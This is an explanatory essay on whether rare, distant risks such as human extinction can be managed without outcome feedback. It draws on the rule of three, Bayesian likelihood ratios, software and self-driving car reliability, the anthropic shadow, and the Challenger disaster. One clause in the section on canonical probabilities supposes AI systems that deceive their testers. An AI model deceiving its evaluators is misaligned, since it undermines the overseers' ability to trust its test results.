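# Can rare, distant risks be managed when progress cannot be measured?

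## What is the argument that rare, distant risks cannot be managed?

People usually manage a risk by acting, watching what happens and adjusting. Road engineers count crashes and hospitals count infections to see whether last year's changes helped. Some risks produce no events to count. A war that ends civilisation has a small chance of breaking out in any one year, and people trying to reduce that chance may work for a whole career without learning whether they have succeeded. Some writers have concluded that nobody can usefully manage such a risk, or at least that money and effort would do more good elsewhere.

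An organisation that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets in a district where malaria is common can count cases before and after, compare them with cases in a neighbouring district that had no nets, and change its methods if cases do not fall. An organisation that works to prevent human extinction cannot check its results this way. If it cut the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would save about four million lives a year on average, given a population of eight billion. But humanity would very probably have survived the year anyway, so the organisation would see the same outcome as one that had achieved nothing.

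### Credences, frequencies and proxies

In this example, "probability" can mean either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is how often something happens, such as the share of children sleeping under nets who fall ill. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number. For malaria the two stay close because people can check their beliefs against the counts and correct them. Nobody has a count of human extinctions, so "1 in 1,000" can only be a credence, however much evidence supports it.

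In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovered would qualify even if some people survived. His first man-made example is the atomic bomb test of 1945, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The estimated probability of such a risk can therefore fall either because someone has made the world safer or because someone has learned that the danger never existed.

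Outcome feedback is information about whether an effort worked, gained by seeing whether the intended result happened. A proxy goal is a measurable target that people pursue because they believe reaching it lowers a risk they cannot measure. For example, nobody can count the nuclear wars that diplomats have prevented, so a campaign might try to reduce the number of missiles on hair-trigger alert, which anyone with the right access can count.

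### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument is short:

1. People observe events, never probabilities.
2. Rare events come too seldom to show whether their probability has changed.
3. Effort without outcome feedback drifts. People carry on with whatever feels productive.
4. So people can manage a rare risk only through proxy goals.
5. But the only real check on a proxy goal is the outcome it stands for, and nobody sees that outcome.

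If all five steps hold, nobody can tell good management of a rare risk from bad. But the steps are of different kinds and do not all need the same sort of answer.

As a matter of logic, people can observe only events, not probabilities. This applies to every probability, including a coin's chance of landing heads, which people estimate by tossing the coin many times and counting the heads. Insurers learn about drivers in much the same way. The point therefore doesn't show by itself that rare risks can't be managed. But learning about a probability takes repeated events, and how much people can learn depends on how many of them there are.

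Whether there are enough observations to measure a risk is a statistical question and a matter of degree. In *Science and Its Limits*, a mid-1980s essay on the problems of regulators, the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions about events whose probability is itself highly uncertain. One of his examples is an experiment to test whether 100 millirems of radiation, a very small dose, causes mutations in mice. Researchers would have to examine many millions of animals to show an effect with 95 percent confidence, which is logically possible but impossible in practice. Measuring the extinction risk in the opening example would require thousands more years of observations.

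The claim that effort drifts without feedback is a psychological claim about how people and organisations behave, so studies of them could refute it. It may well be true of some kinds of work and false of others. Without this claim, the argument shows only that people who work on rare risks cannot prove that they have succeeded, though they might have.

The move to proxy goals follows from the earlier steps if "proxy" is defined broadly enough to cover all indirect evidence, including engineers' calculations of how small failures combine into large ones. The last step depends on an unstated assumption that a proxy can be checked only by watching the final outcome. Medical researchers can check blood pressure against strokes because many patients have strokes, but no such comparison is possible for extinction. However, someone who knows how viruses get out of laboratories can have good reason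 to think that a locked freezer makes an escape less likely, even if they have never seen one. The main dispute is probably whether this kind of knowledge is enough for risks that people understand much less well.

There is also a gap between the fifth step and the conclusion. *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, a reply to one version of the argument, distinguishes whether people can observe the consequences of their actions and correct course from whether they can be confident of the effects without observing them. For existential risks, people cannot do the first, at least in the ordinary sense of an experiment, but the argument holds only if they cannot do the second either.

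### Who has made the argument

This reply answers a version of the argument that Jeff Kaufman (2015) made in a talk, *Why Global Poverty?*, which he says he wrote in the two hours before giving it. He was speaking at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out where a given amount of money or time does the most good, and he wanted to show that global poverty deserved priority. He cited a very rough estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bed nets could save a life for around $2,300. He granted that human extinction would be terrible and that very few people were working on the danger from advanced AI. Having few people working on a cause normally counts in its favour, because an extra donation goes further where there are few others. But he objected, "how do you know if you're making progress?"

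The question comes from a general view of why charity is hard. A customer who buys something useless can complain or go to another shop, but a stranger who receives something useless from a donor has little power to complain and may not even know what was supposed to arrive. Kaufman argued that donors can fix this by involving the people they mean to help, giving them money instead of goods, or running experiments to see which kinds of help work. These methods are meant to keep donors from believing they are helping when they are not.

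He could not see how to build such an arrangement for AI. Researchers might decide that a safe AI must have certain properties, and set out to prove theorems they think would help secure them. They might succeed, and mathematicians might admire the results. But if the researchers were wrong about which mathematics was useful, they would have no way to find out: "Everything will still seem like it's going well." In the terms of the five steps, the theorems are a proxy goal, and the admiration is feedback only on that proxy. The researchers would get plenty of encouraging feedback about the wrong thing, which is a slightly different danger from getting no feedback.

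Kaufman's claim was narrower than the general argument. He put the risks on a continuum from asteroids, where people understood the danger fairly well and governments already paid for the search, to AI. So he did not hold that a risk was unmanageable just because it was rare. Kaufman (2022) was no longer happy with the talk's treatment of existential risk.

Parts of the argument are much older than the talk. Schell (1982) wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* that once people know nuclear war might lead to extinction, they have no right to gamble, because after a loss nobody would ever get another chance. Bostrom similarly argued that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, because it relies on seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it.

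These writers draw very different conclusions from nearly the same premise. Schell argued that because there is no second chance, people must treat the mere possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty. Bostrom concluded that people need foresight and a willingness to pay for preventive action before any disaster has shown the need. Kaufman took the lack of feedback as a reason to favor bed nets. The premise alone does not settle which of them is right. But Bostrom's remedy raises Kaufman's question, since people who rely on foresight still need some way to tell good foresight from bad.

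### The harsher version

A stronger form of the argument attributes the problem to human psychology. It draws on construal-level theory, which describes how people think about distant things. *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict* explains that the theory calls high-level, global and unchanging information "far" and detailed, incidental and changeable information "near", and that the distance need not be physical. The blogger and economist Robin Hanson adds his own claim that thinking in the far mode serves largely to manage social appearances.

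The harsher version is that beliefs about remote matters have no connection with reality at all, however intelligent the people who hold them. On this view, people who reason without data do worse than chance outside a few technical fields such as physics. They usually escape the consequences because they never act on their grand opinions. Intellectuals are thought to be in more danger because they value consistency and may begin to live by what they believe, with results that range from waste to atrocity. The advice is to work only where the world provides some feedback, and to prefer a modest benefit to a large chance of harm.

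This claim goes well beyond its evidence. Construal-level theory concerns how abstractly people think, and an abstract thought may still be accurate. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses centuries ahead. The exception for physics suggests that the harm comes from missing tests and weak theory, and that distance itself causes little of it. "Worse than chance" is also an odd claim, because if it were true of yes-or-no questions, forecasters could improve by reversing all their answers. These objections do not answer the concern about motive. When no result can prove a belief wrong, people may keep it for the standing or company it brings them, and they may not notice that they are doing so.

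### Four properties that the argument runs together

Discussions of "rare, distant risks" tend to mix together four properties. A disaster may be rare, distant in time, unprecedented, or fatal to everyone who might have observed it. Each property interferes with feedback differently, and many real risks have only one or two of them.

Meltdowns are **rare** at any one nuclear reactor, but the world has many reactors, and their experience adds up. Engineers count it in reactor-years, one reactor running for one year. Weinberg used a figure of 500 light-water reactors, the common type, which together produce 500 reactor-years every calendar year. With the numbers from the extinction example, if each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a core melt per year, the world would see one about every two years. At 1 in 2,000, it would see one about every four. Over two decades that is roughly ten accidents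 against five. Luck would blur the difference for a while, but regulators would not have to wait many lifetimes to notice it.

The actual record was somewhat like this. The core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came after only about 700 reactor-years of light-water operation, much earlier than the leading official estimate suggested. By the time of *Science and Its Limits*, another 1,500 or so reactor-years had passed without a melt, and Weinberg could write that time "annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen. He was more guarded about their consequences, such as cancers from very low doses of radiation. Adding up reactor-years also assumes that the reactors are alike, and the one at Three Mile Island differed from those in the official study. Still, engineers could examine the damaged reactor, and the whole industry could act on what they found.

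Rare risks and distant risks are different, though people often treat them as the same. A person who starts smoking at eighteen may develop lung cancer at sixty. That harm is distant, but it is neither rare among smokers nor new, and doctors have millions of cases to study. The delay makes feedback slow, perhaps too slow to arrive during the career of the official who raised the tobacco tax, but it does arrive. A rare disaster, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, could happen tomorrow.

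Some risks have no precedent. Before the atomic test of 1945, there had been no atomic explosions to count, so the builders could judge the risk of disaster only from theory. That risk was not distant, since the result would come within moments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the same point about extinction caused by AI. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. The essay argues that no past cases are close enough to extinction by AI to yield a probability fit for public policy. It acknowledges that this is a matter of degree, because no two events are exactly alike and someone always has to judge which cases are comparable.

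Some physicists have speculated that our part of the universe is not in its most stable state, and that a particle accelerator experiment might tip it into a more stable one. Bostrom describes a bubble of destruction that would then spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its way. Nobody would be left to record that the safety assessment had been wrong. Cosmic rays provide indirect evidence against the danger, since they collide in nature with far more energy than accelerators of the time could reach, but nobody could have survived to report a collision that did create such a bubble.

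Some authors think that this last difficulty distorts the whole historical record. They call the histories that nobody could have survived to observe the "anthropic shadow", and argue that survivors will tend to underestimate the danger, like an investor who studies only the firms still in business. Thomas argues against this claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Even if he is right, a catastrophe that would kill everyone can never provide the kind of lesson that Three Mile Island did.

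A large asteroid impact is rare and might be fatal to everyone, but it has precedents, whose craters geologists can date and measure. Extinction through a new technology may have all the properties except distance, and the five steps apply most strongly to it. Reactor operators had hundreds of machines running side by side, and after one failed they could change the others. Humanity is a single case, so it gains only one year of experience per year, and nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

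## How much can years without a disaster tell us?

Years without a disaster provide some evidence about the risk, but how much depends on the number of years and how small the risk is. If a disaster had a one-in-two chance of striking each year, ten years without one would be very surprising, and people who lived through them could fairly conclude that the chance was lower. If the chance were one in a thousand, they would expect ten years without a disaster whether or not anyone had done anything about the danger.

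### The rule of three

Doctors face a small version of this problem with a new operation. Suppose a surgeon has performed one 100 times and no patient has died. If each operation carried a 5 percent chance of death, the chance that all 100 patients would survive is about 0.6 percent (0.95^100), so a death rate that high is hard to believe. If the risk were 1 percent, the chance would be about 37 percent, so the surgeon's record doesn't rule out a 1 percent death rate.

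Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent. They look for the rate p at which a clean record over n trials would have had only a 5 percent chance, and they reject anything higher:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and a surgeon would need 3,000 operations without a death to bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000.

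The rule also works for years. The world has gone about 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, so the upper limit is 3/80, or a little under 4 percent a year. That limit excludes very little, since a risk of 3 percent a year is below it and would make a war more likely than not within 23 years. The calculation also treats the years as independent trials with the same risk, but the Cold War years were probably not much like the years after them.

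The 95 percent limit leaves out everything people knew beforehand, so it does not mean they should be 95 percent sure the risk lies below it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also criticises the rule as too pessimistic, especially when people combine several risks. If neither of two unrelated hazards has occurred in 100 years, the rule gives a limit of 3 percent a year for each, which adds up to 6 percent for the pair. But applying the rule directly to the pair gives 3 percent, because those 100 years also passed without either hazard.

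### Telling one small risk from another

People who work to reduce a risk want to know more than its upper limit. They want to know whether they have changed it. Take the example of an organisation that may have cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The tool for comparing the two possibilities is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one of them is true than if the other is. For a quiet century it works out as follows:

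1. If the risk is still 1 in 1,000, the chance of a quiet century is 0.999^100, or 0.905.
2. If the risk has fallen to 1 in 2,000, the chance is 0.9995^100, or 0.951.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.951 / 0.905, or about 1.05.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, one multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Someone who began at even odds that the effort had worked would end the century at 1.05 to 1, a probability of 51 percent. Each further quiet century multiplies the odds by 1.05 again. Reaching 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, would take ln 20 / ln 1.0513 = 3.00 / 0.0500 = 60 quiet centuries, or 6,000 years.

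Humanity would also have to survive those 6,000 years, and even at the lower risk its chance of doing so is only about 5 percent. So if an organisation had halved the risk, the disaster would very probably happen before anyone had good evidence of the reduction.

A larger effect would show only a little sooner. Even if the organisation had removed the risk altogether, observers would need about 3,000 quiet years to reach the same odds of 20 to 1. (This is the rule of three again, since both use ln 20, which is about 3.) A larger starting risk helps far more. If a danger fell from 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 20, people could reach the same odds in about 55 quiet years.

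Observing many cases at once helps too, since 500 similar reactors accumulate 6,000 reactor-years in twelve years. An accident is twice as probable at the higher rate as at the lower, so a single accident would offset the evidence from nearly 1,400 reactor-years without one.

### Testing software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same limit with computers that control aircraft. Designers of such systems have traditionally aimed for a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion, on missions of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) asked how long a tester would have to run a system to confirm the strictest of these targets, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy could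 expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

One possible solution is to extrapolate from the repairs. Programmers find a bug, fix it, measure how often the program still fails, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

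Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles only one input a day in service, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough. Calendar time matters only because it usually limits the number of trials. But a flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs every second, so its testers cannot save time this way.

The software researcher Bev Littlewood similarly argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". In a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, he added that a system might actually reach an extremely high reliability, but "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time." This applies well beyond software, since testing can fail to show that a system is safe even when it is.

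The limit applies only to extreme claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worried that engineers who only follow a standard, without trying to measure reliability, may miss chances to reduce the risk.

### Self-driving cars and the return of feedback

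Self-driving cars began with the same difficulty and have partly overcome it. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than this. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

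That is the easiest question, since it assumes a perfect record. Harder questions need more miles, and commoner events need fewer:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events at all, that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
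| That it is 20 percent better than human drivers (with an 80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet drove only 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test-driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation.

Google's project became the company Waymo, which carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the company has since reported 271.3 million through June. Its cars therefore drove about 50 million miles in three months, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would drive in a year.

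Over that much driving, the difference in more common kinds of crashes is clear. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58). Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Differences in deaths are harder to detect. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so a fleet with one or two deaths would be hard to distinguish from average human drivers. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test for a difference, and it does not report deaths separately. It relies instead on the broader category that includes them, and on simulations of past fatal crashes, in which its software avoided most of the collisions.

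The company makes these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that the government requires and publishes the data for others to check. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars keep to city streets that the company has mapped in advance. Strigini (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the mileage calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its software, but a new version might contain a fault that could not have appeared in the earlier miles. If every car received that version on the same day, the cars would no longer be independent trials.

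Even so, a question that seemed to need centuries of testing has become partly answerable within about ten years. Waymo gathered the evidence by putting cars on public roads before anyone could settle the question about deaths. That was tolerable because a bad crash harms a few people, and the company and its regulators can still respond.

### Where the starting belief decides

When evidence is thin, people's beliefs barely change. Suppose an optimist gives odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower yearly risk in the extinction example, and a pessimist gives 100 to 1 in favor of the higher. After a century without extinction, the optimist's odds rise to 105 to 1 and the pessimist's fall to 95 to 1. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and they disagree almost as much as before.

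Treating every possible yearly rate of nuclear war as equally likely is a strong opinion, even if it seems neutral, because it makes a rate above 50 percent a year as likely as one below. Someone who starts with that assumption and then sees 80 years without a nuclear war should put the chance of another 80 at only about one half. Someone who was sure from the start that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 should put that chance above 92 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, recommends using an informative prior when no events have been observed. This is a starting belief that draws on whatever people know from other sources.

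That advice works if people agree on what they know from elsewhere. An argument from 2026 holds that for some catastrophes they never will. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, settle on nearly the same number. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even if nothing like it has happened before, because every new sighting narrows its orbit and everyone accepts the same laws of motion. The chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity is supposed to be non-canonical, for these reasons:

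- One theory predicts disaster and another predicts safety, but both fit everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and another year of data leaves each side where it was.
- The two sides also start from different places, because each has its own idea of which explanations are simple and therefore likely.
- New evidence may even drive them apart. If an AI system finds many security holes in software, one side may see a more dangerous attacker and the other a better defender.
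- The event itself may lack a clear definition. No finite record can confirm that humanity has lost its potential permanently, since it might always recover later.

The first point's arithmetic is correct, but its premise is doubtful. Two theories can both predict no disaster so far and still differ about many other things, such as how often AI systems deceive their testers or whether companies catch the problem in time. A defender of the argument can reply that each side will adjust its theory to fit whatever happens. But a theory that could fit any result gave only a modest probability to the actual one, so the result should count in favor of a rival that predicted it in advance. Whether the theories in this dispute make such predictions depends on their content, and no theorem can settle it.

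The claim about diverging evidence has a similar gap. Whether the two sides converge, stay apart or drift further apart depends on how much of the new evidence pushes them together and how much pushes them in opposite directions. The argument depends on a large share pushing them in opposite directions, but it includes no measurement of that share.

The argument is framed around unprecedented events, but it doesn't cover all of them. The atomic test of 1945 had no precedent, yet physicists could calculate whether it would ignite the air because they agreed on how that kind of burning would work. Disagreement about the mechanism is what makes a probability non-canonical. The problem of definition also affects extinction much less than it affects a permanent loss of potential, because extinction is fairly easy to define.

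When people disagree about what would cause a disaster, years without one will not resolve the disagreement, and a precise figure for the risk mostly reflects the theory behind it. A policy can still make sense if it is worth its cost across the whole range of reasonable estimates. The remedy proposed in the argument is for the two sides to agree beforehand on an event that would have to precede the disaster, and on which way each would change its view if that event occurred. For a pandemic, this might be sustained spread of a new virus from person to person.

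### Records that only survivors can read

For the worst disasters, a record of quiet years may be biased as well as weak evidence, because nobody could have survived to observe a history that included such a disaster. The calculations so far leave out this effect, which is called the anthropic shadow.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated in *Anthropic Shadow* how far survivors could underestimate the risk of a disaster that might have wiped them out. Their example is a disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that has a 50 percent chance of striking in a given period and leaves survivors only 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would have an eruption, and 50 of those would have survivors. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption makes 550 with survivors, of which only 50, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The survivors would therefore observe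 a rate of about 9 percent when the true rate was 50 percent, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. If the disaster never left survivors, no surviving planet would have one in its past, however likely the disaster was.

Thomas accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion because it leaves out the evidence that the observers exist. Planets with frequent deadly eruptions rarely last long, so a planet that has lasted probably doesn't have them.

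To see how the two effects combine, suppose a planet has come through eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and its people want to compare a true rate of one in two with a true rate of one in eleven. Survival through eleven periods is about 281 times more probable at the lower rate. Given survival, a record with one eruption is about 3.9 times more probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72, so the evidence as a whole favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. This ratio does not depend on how deadly the eruptions are, and it is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses.

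Thomas calls it base-rate neglect to look only at the second effect. A doctor makes the same mistake by looking only at a test result and forgetting how common the disease is.

The intuition behind the anthropic shadow comes partly from a comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, a fisher who catches only large fish learns nothing about the small ones. Thomas replies that if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be evidence that the pond held no small fish. He thinks human survival resembles the case of the designed net, because whether anyone is here to look depends on how often disasters happen.

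Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen the Earth destroyed but did not, so she can clearly count its survival as evidence that disasters are rare. Thomas argues that people on Earth should draw the same conclusion, because they know the same facts about its history.

This reply depends on a disputed philosophical premise about how people should reason about their own place in the world. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary circumstances, when they already know who they are. A rival approach starts from an imaginary state in which people do not know which person they are, out of everyone who ever lives. Learning who they are is then evidence for worlds with few people, and this changes the estimate because deadly disasters reduce the number of people. Thomas calls this starting point bizarre and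 would rather not let ordinary reasoning about coins and volcanoes depend on it, though he admits that the point will be controversial. His position seems the more natural one, but data cannot settle the disagreement.

If he is right, we can learn a good deal from a long survival record. Human beings have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the natural risk of extinction, from causes such as volcanoes and asteroids, below about 1 in 67,000 a year. But we can't use that record to estimate the risk from dangers that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and newer technologies for less.

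*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox (2025)* describes a related problem that Thomas's argument does not remove. One civilisation watches for asteroids and deflects them, and another ignores them. As long as both survive, both will judge that their policy has worked. Each quiet year gives the careless civilisation some reason to feel safer, but very little if the yearly risk is small. The watchful one can also count the asteroids it had to deflect, and so estimate the danger and check its equipment, while the careless one will have no reason to change its policy until an asteroid hits.

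## What happens when people work without feedback?

The argument's psychological claim is that people's effort drifts without feedback on outcomes, because they keep doing whatever feels productive. Nobody has tested this on people who work to prevent extinction. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory gambles, professionals whose judgments others could check, space shuttle managers and engineers, and voters deciding which politicians to reward.

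### Odds learned from experience

People can learn about a risk from stated odds or from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether the two lead to the same choices. They offered 100 students at the Technion in Haifa pairs of gambles with small real payoffs. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble. Pressing a button drew a result from its gamble, and students could press both as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

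These are four of the six problems, with the share of students who chose the first option:

| Options | Rare event | After reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of winning 4 points, or 3 points for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10 percent chance of losing 32 points, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, or 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
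| 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 points, or 25 percent chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The second problem is like deciding whether to pay for protection against a disaster. Students could accept a loss of 3 points or take a risk that loses 3.2 on average. Twice as many took the risk when they had learned the odds by sampling as when they had read them. In the last two problems the rare event was a prize, and students who had sampled were less willing to bet on it than those who had read the odds. In each case the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less than its odds warranted, while those who read the odds chose as if it mattered more.

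One reason is that the samplers stopped early, typically after about 15 button presses per problem, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its odds. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who had seen fewer large losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent results also counted for more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

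Researchers dispute how much of this is psychology. As Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, critics attributed the gap to sampling error, because a student who has never seen a loss makes no mental mistake by leaving it out. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. The dispute hardly matters for a very rare disaster. Someone who works for 40 years on a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year has a 96 percent chance of never seeing the disaster, so judging from their own experience alone, they would put the danger at zero however well they reason.

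The experiment is only a rough guide to how people treat the risk of extinction, because its "rare" events had chances of up to 20 percent. People who worry about extinction have also mostly read about it, so they should resemble the students who gave small chances too much weight. The operators of a dangerous plant are more like the samplers. But reading the odds may not keep people cautious for long. In later experiments people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the sure loss at first, but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of seeing results.

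### When intuition becomes skill

Experienced people often rely on intuition, and some of them are right to. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments. They expected to disagree when they began work on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

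Nurses in newborn intensive care units can meet both conditions. They see many infants, and blood tests soon reveal which ones are infected. Some nurses could recognise a dangerous infection before it showed up in tests, partly from signs that the medical literature had not yet described. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if a public sign reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

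Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

People who work without feedback can't judge from their own confidence whether they are wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he had come to know each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein also describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and become equally confident in their long-term ones,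 where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". For instance, a biosafety inspector might be excellent at sensing which laboratories are careless but have no special insight into the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people.

This supports the psychological step, but only for intuition. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path without relying on intuition, and other astronomers can check the calculation. Simple statistical formulas are another alternative, and they often outperform human judges when the cues are weak. But Kahneman and Klein note that building such a formula requires a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and neither is available for extinction.

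### Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

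Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last. A run that long had a 79 percent chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.27, so the successes gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. They could not even rule out a risk of 11 percent. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was a better guide. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that great care might bring this a little below 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, about 1 in 68.

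The managers were also getting more useful feedback. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the designers had never intended. After one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. An engineer would call that a failed design, because a safety factor is meant for unexpected loads and this load was expected. Nobody at NASA understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could know that it would stop at a third.

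Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in the same way. Inspectors had found cracks in the turbine blades, which counted as failures under the civil aviation rules NASA had started from. Officials first set the permitted running time at 1,375 seconds, a point at which a crack had already appeared. They also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

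Feynman thought that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether to persuade themselves or other people. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that people at NASA mostly followed the rules. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the last flight's damage became the standard for judging the next. She called this the normalization of deviance. Her account is more worrying for anyone who manages rare risks, because replacing dishonest managers with honest ones would not prevent the problem she described.

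Experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that people often treat near misses as successes. They asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but people rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one. People who learned of earlier lucky escapes also became more willing to take a risk themselves. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when the description made a near miss look like a disaster that had almost happened, and less cautious when it made the near miss look like a disaster that had been avoided.

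Challenger therefore fits the five-step argument imperfectly. According to the argument, people drift because they get no feedback. But NASA had a good deal of information from the damaged seals, although how much such near misses can reveal about a probability is a separate question. Some engineers interpreted the damage correctly and argued against the launch the night before. The organisation drifted anyway, because it treated every safe landing as the result that mattered.

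### Why prevention earns little credit

Even people who keep their standards high need funding. In a democracy, that often depends on voters, who don't see the floods that levees prevent. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) looked for this effect by comparing federal disaster spending in American counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

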